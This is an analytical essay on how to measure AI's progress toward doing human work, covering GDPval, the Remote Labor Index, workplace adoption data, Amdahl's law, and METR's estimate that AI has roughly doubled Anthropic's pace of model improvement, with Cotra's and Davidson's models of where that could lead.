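The biggest difference is probably the kind of work. GDPval is mostly documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which suit a language model. The index has much more design, video, audio and 3D modelling, where an agent has to look at or listen to what it has made and correct it. Mazeika and colleagues interpret GDPval's results as near parity on tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. They see this as a sign that AI can help with a lot of work, but not that it can take over whole projects.

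Length is a tempting explanation, since the freelance projects took people about four times as long on average. But by July 2026, models' success on the index didn't fall as human working time rose. Some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, defeated the models, while they finished some long ones in minutes. METR's curve therefore doesn't fit this wider range of work. (On GDPval, models did win less often on longer tasks.)

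Having to get every part of a project right matters more than the project's length. Suppose a project has ten parts, the client rejects it if any part is poor, and an agent's success on each part is independent of its success on the others. An agent that succeeds at 69% of the parts completes 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.5%, of the projects. One that succeeds at 92% of the parts completes about 43%. A moderate improvement on the parts could therefore produce most of the jump in the index between October 2025 and November 2026. Real projects aren't this regular, but the example shows why a low automation rate is poor evidence that AI is far from being able to do the work.

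Partial credit can make AI look closer to doing human work than it is. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%, but even their successors fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. A report that is two thirds right may be a useful draft, but someone still has to find and fix what is wrong.

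### How much people use AI at work

Actual use of AI is far behind these scores. According to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, about a quarter of US businesses use AI, and over 60% of businesses in computing and publishing do. A business counts as a user even if only one employee uses AI. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), Gallup reports that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. The share of employees who use AI can exceed the share of businesses that do because large firms employ many people and some employees use AI that their employer hasn't formally adopted.

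Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the O\*NET task they resemble. Its January 2026 report found that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations, up from 36% a year earlier. The 49% figure pools all the data collected so far, so it can't fall as more data is added. It also covers only one company's users and doesn't show how much of each task Claude did.

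In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic compared Claude's recorded use with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of which tasks language models could speed up. In computer and mathematical occupations, models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude's recorded use covered only 33%. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), however, found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022.

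### Why ability doesn't turn straight into use or replacement

Checking AI's work takes time, and GDPval has unusually good data on how much. An expert needed 404 minutes for an average task, and GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times faster, in 4.5 minutes. But reading and judging the result took an expert 109 minutes. If it wasn't good enough, which Patwardhan and colleagues assume happened 61% of the time, the expert had to do the whole task anyway:

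expected time = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

So the expert finished only 1.12 times as fast with AI as without it. With the older GPT-4o, the expert would have been slower than working alone. The calculation slightly understates the benefit of AI, because people can often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again, and they get quicker at checking. But even if the AI's work were good enough 90% of the time, the expert would be only 2.6 times as fast and would spend most of the working time checking.

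AI can also be too expensive to use. In July the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computation for each freelance project, not much less than the median of $200 that people charged. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Prices for a given level of ability tend to fall quickly, as they did on the ARC-AGI puzzles, so this obstacle may not last long.

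Even when companies use AI heavily, they may not need fewer people. Suppose AI halves the hours a designer spends on each project. If the number of projects stays the same, clients need half as many designers. If lower prices double the number of projects, they need as many as before. The share of tasks AI can do doesn't determine which outcome occurs, so employment can't show how close AI is to human level. Mass unemployment could begin well before AI can do every job, or jobs could remain plentiful until AI is very close to that point.

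### Why 90% automated is not 90% of the way

Work that AI can't do also limits the benefit of what it can. Suppose AI makes 90% of a job ten times faster and leaves the other 10% unchanged, measuring both shares by the time they used to take. A job that took 100 hours now takes 9 hours for the automated part and 10 for the rest:

overall speed-up = 100 ÷ (9 + 10) ≈ 5.3

AI does nine tenths of the job, but the remaining tenth now takes more than half the time. Even if AI did its part instantly, the whole job would still take 10 hours, so speeding up that part could never make the job more than ten times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after an engineer who applied it to computers in the 1960s.

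| Share of the job that goes ten times faster | Whole job goes faster by |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times |
| 100% | 10 times |

Going from 90% to 99% of tasks adds almost as much speed as the first 90% did. Someone who watches only the economic effects may therefore think AI is making little progress, then see a sudden jump as it takes over the last few tasks. The same calculation applies to AI research, where agents may do most of the coding while people still choose the experiments.

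The example assumes that the last 10% is indispensable, though businesses can sometimes drop or rearrange such steps. For instance, a firm might replace a weekly meeting with a written report that AI can prepare. But the remaining steps may be the hardest to automate, such as winning a client's trust or taking legal responsibility for a decision.

The share of tasks AI can automate doesn't show how far it is from automating the rest. Getting from 0% to 90% might take two years and the last 10% another ten, or a single improvement, such as reliable memory, might let AI do most of the remaining tasks. Davidson's model includes an explicit guess at how much effective compute it would take to get from 20% to 100% of tasks.

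### Which work belongs in the total

The measured share also depends on whether projects are counted by number or weighted by price. Manus completed 2.5% of the freelance projects, but these were cheaper than average, so they accounted for only $1,720 of the $143,991 that people had charged for all the projects, or 1.2%.

Both tests leave out most work. GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, less than a third of US wages, and its 220 published tasks cover 14% of the tasks O\*NET lists for those occupations. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work and projects that involve dealing with clients or working in a team. Fable 5.2's 41.3% is therefore a share of a particular set of freelance projects, not of all remote work or all work. Nilsson's test would include cleaners and care workers, who are missing from both of these tests.

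Some researchers would narrow the total further. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) think tasks shouldn't be chosen by share of GDP, because they expect AI to earn its first trillion dollars in fields where very capable models are worth their cost. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design, biology and finance and omits government, real estate and insurance. When they released it in November 2026, the best model scored 12%. The benchmark is reasonable for comparing the best models but poor for measuring the distance to human-level AI, because it omits ordinary jobs that AI may not be able to do.

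Any fixed list of work also goes out of date. About three quarters of American workers farmed in 1800, and fewer than 2% do now. A measure based on the jobs of 1800 would have shown machines doing most human work long before computers existed, even though those machines were nowhere near human-level AI. People moved to work that the machines couldn't do, much of it new. David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles didn't exist in 1940.

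The same could happen with AI. If it takes over the projects in the Remote Labor Index, freelancers will probably offer something else, and the index will approach 100% while people still have plenty to do. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, treats the index's rise as part of a contest between AI's expanding abilities and people's expanding comparative advantage (the work they do relatively well). The index can only measure AI's abilities, because its set of projects is fixed.

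Mazeika and colleagues think AI may be different from earlier machines. When calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, those people could learn other work that calculators couldn't do. An AI system that could do all of today's remote work, without having trained specifically for the test, would probably have most of the general skills people use to learn new jobs. Nilsson's condition was similar: the machine should be able to learn a job as a new employee does. Researchers could test this ability by giving models kinds of work that didn't exist when the models were trained, but the index's 240 projects are all work that people had already done by 2025.

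## How much AI speeds up AI research

Some forecasters care most about AI's ability to do AI research, because that ability could bring other advances sooner. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, progress speeds up, and forecasters who extend past trends predict dates that are too late. According to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, which describes a pilot forecasting study, some economic models predict that automating AI research would compress many years of progress into months.

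Fully automating AI research is a much narrower endpoint than human-level AI. AI researchers work at computers and can check many of their results with software, conditions that suit today's models best. A system that could run an entire AI laboratory might still be unable to care for a patient or wire a house.

The usual measure is the research speed-up, or how much faster AI development goes because AI does part of the work. The speed-up doesn't measure how much of the work AI still can't do. For example, a twofold speed-up could come from AI that does half the work almost instantly and none of the rest.

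### Developers who misjudged their own speed

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

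The slowdown is out of date. In February 2026, METR concluded from a follow-up that newer models probably make developers faster. But it could no longer measure how much faster, because some developers refused to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the others. It saves 25% of the time overall, but if the developer holds back the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial would show no saving.

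Many developers had also started running several agents at once. Someone who used to finish one task in two hours might now finish four in that time, though each task still takes two hours from start to finish.

Companies can survey their staff instead, but the 2025 trial gives good reason to distrust the answers. Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models posed little risk of automating research. In its review of that survey, METR (2026) cited its earlier research on the unreliability of such answers, criticised the small sample and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

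Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code per engineer had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

It is also unclear what people mean when they call themselves four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* counts a company as having a fourfold speed-up only if it would be just as happy without AI but with technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The piece considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were helping that much.

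### METR's estimate for Anthropic

One way around these problems is to measure how fast a company's models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with internal data. For eleven weeks, METR's staff studied Anthropic's benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

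The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The wider range therefore better reflects how precisely the index can measure the speedup.

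When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the index did understate the earlier models, the acceleration is smaller than it looks.

The result also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI improving AI.) In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the commenter dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also matches the data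 well. If that is right, Anthropic sped up, but by less than METR's central estimate.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said the details could help other AI developers go faster. Readers therefore can't settle the matter themselves and have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

There are some reasons to trust it. METR took no payment and disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a large acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

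In August, Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, a more cautious account than its private one. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

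METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the cause, but it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest of these. Anthropic's staff disagree on how much of the acceleration is due to AI, and METR's reasons for its own figure are partly redacted.

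The blogger nostalgebraist, who had criticised Cotra's biological anchors, suggests a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Anthropic may be getting the same gain from training models to reason at length that OpenAI got earlier. On Epoch's public index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started this kind of training. Nobody credited coding agents, which weren't good enough yet. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

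A one-time change in training methods is a serious alternative explanation for the faster pace, and another year at the current pace wouldn't rule it out. OpenAI's faster rate stayed roughly constant after 2024, so such a change can raise the pace for a long time. If AI is the cause instead, the pace should probably keep rising as the models get better at research, unless something else holds it back.

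### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows why AI must have made researchers much more than twice as fast if it has doubled the rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra treats progress in capabilities as growth in effective compute, the product of training computation and algorithmic gains. If each used to contribute 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the total was 1. If the total doubles to 2 while computation still contributes 0.5, algorithms must contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. If algorithms had instead been contributing twice as much as computation, they would need to speed up 2.5 times. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

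This step assumes that gaining AECI points twice as fast means gaining orders of magnitude of effective compute twice as fast. That may not hold, because the index's scale comes from fitting benchmark scores.

Next she asks how much extra labour would produce those algorithmic gains. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so she uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, and assumes that both matter equally:

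rate of algorithmic gains ∝ √(research labour × computation for experiments)

If AI increases only the amount of research labour, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

The estimate depends heavily on the equal weighting. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same gains would need only about 2.7 to 4.8 times the labour, and with an exponent of 0.3 they would need 10 to 39 times as much.

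Cotra's last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. Before AI helped much, companies kept up a steady pace by hiring more people and buying more chips. At twice the pace, they use up the easier ideas sooner, but their human workforce still grows at about the old rate. AI's contribution must therefore keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months at that pace, the necessary gain in labour may have reached about tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

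She uses "a tenfold gain" to mean that each researcher in effect has ten days for every calendar day, not that each has become a team of ten. She doubts that Anthropic could have got the same effect by hiring any number of people.

The starting figure affects the result even more than it might seem. This table applies Cotra's first two steps to several of METR's estimates, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find:

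| Overall speed-up | Algorithmic gains must speed up by | Research labour must rise by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, lowest alternative | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 1.4, all developers included | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 2, METR's overall judgement | 2.5 to 3 | 6 to 9 |
| 2.9, highest alternative | 3.9 to 4.8 | 15 to 23 |

Cotra notes that her tenfold figure is close to the average estimate Anthropic's staff gave in October, which was that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. But the staff's estimates came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down, so the staff's estimates add little support for Cotra's figure.

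### What Davidson concludes

Cotra warns that if faster research produces AI that speeds up research even more, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Tom Davidson, who modelled this feedback in 2023, is more cautious. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he separates two conclusions that people might draw from METR's findings. He considers the findings strong evidence for one of them, that AI will soon fully automate AI research, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster.

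The other is that, once research is automated, progress will keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He changed his mind about this only moderately. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips, better AI must add enough research labour, that labour must add enough to the total research effort, and that effort must improve AI enough in turn.

Davidson thinks the first of these links is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour. The last link looks slightly stronger too. People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of it further, because they have to explain why research now produces more progress for the same effort.

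Computing power could become the limit at the middle link. By Amdahl's law, if an experiment takes a day to set up and two days to run, help with coding can never bring the total below two days. Progress has apparently doubled without faster growth in computing power, and Davidson concludes that this rules out the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. Computing power could still become a limit later. Some algorithms may also outperform older ones only in larger training runs, as transformers seem to, so labour alone might not be enough to find the next ones.

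OpenAI's experience this summer suggests that chips are already scarce. In August, new security rules cut the computing power going to OpenAI's training experiments with Astra-class models by 59% in a week. Experiments with other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make AI progress two to three times faster even if it doesn't lead to runaway progress, and he doesn't think the world could cope with that pace either.

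### OpenAI's activity figures

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI than about how much faster its models are improving. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using over $600 of AI computation a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth used over $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every one that people in the research organisation worked. Until June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked.

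Running time measures effort, though, so three agents stuck on a bug count as much as three that fix it. Researchers were also contributing code faster, and the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since records began in January 2025. But OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown significantly, so researchers might have run more experiments anyway.

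Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical support, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. This evidence is harder to explain away, and agents seem to be removing a real bottleneck. But very little of what agents write is research planning, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

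OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures. nostalgebraist sees only one speed-up in OpenAI's public record, in 2024, though one might expect another if heavy use of agents were enough to double progress. This isn't strong evidence against an effect, because agents only began to work more total hours than people in June, and the models they helped build may not have come out yet.

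OpenAI announced an automated research intern in September, and its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Information reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had given both dates the previous autumn, so they are targets rather than extrapolations from the new data. The March 2028 date is at least consistent with METR's recent trend, in which task lengths double every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow 32-fold in 18 months, from three working days to 96. But an automated researcher would also need better judgement about what to work on.

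### Choosing the next experiment

According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. But more experiments help only if some are worth running, and each one uses scarce computing power.

If AI became good at choosing experiments, computing power would hold research back less. If better choices let researchers learn twice as much from the same chips, the effect in Cotra's formula would be the same as doubling the computation, and algorithmic gains would come about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2). A real laboratory might gain less, because large training runs raise problems that small experiments don't.

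Senior researchers also decide which questions to study. Models still seem weak at this, since METR found none of the evaluations designed by models to be useful. A model can be very good at finding the most efficient way to answer a question and still be poor at deciding which questions are worth answering. According to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

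### What would count against the speed-up

Anthropic's next models will be the simplest test of whether the acceleration lasts. The trend in METR's graph is about 29 AECI points a year, compared with about 15 at the old rate. If the faster pace continues, the best model should gain 14 or 15 points over six months. A gain of only 7 or 8, counting unreleased models, would suggest the acceleration was temporary.

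Benchmarks chosen by Anthropic can't show on their own whether its models are improving faster, especially since many of those benchmarks are nearly saturated. If the models kept gaining points on AECI twice as fast as before but didn't improve any faster on new tests written by outsiders, the doubling would mostly be due to the benchmarks used.

Comparing companies would help show whether AI caused the speedup. The case that it did would be weaker if a company whose researchers barely used agents sped up as much as Anthropic, or if several companies used agents just as heavily as Anthropic for a year and their models improved no faster.

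Anthropic could test Cotra's tenfold figure directly by randomly assigning some research teams to work without AI for a month. If she is right, those teams should get through about a tenth of their usual work. If they managed half, either AI hasn't doubled the pace of progress or her formula overestimates how much labour a doubling takes. Competing companies are unlikely to run this experiment, but a security incident that cut off access to AI agents for a few weeks would provide some of the same information.

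The prediction of runaway progress could fail even if the doubling is real, because it requires the pace to keep rising. If progress is still only twice the old rate in late 2027, after another year of better models and more agents, the feedback is weaker than the naive extrapolation assumes.
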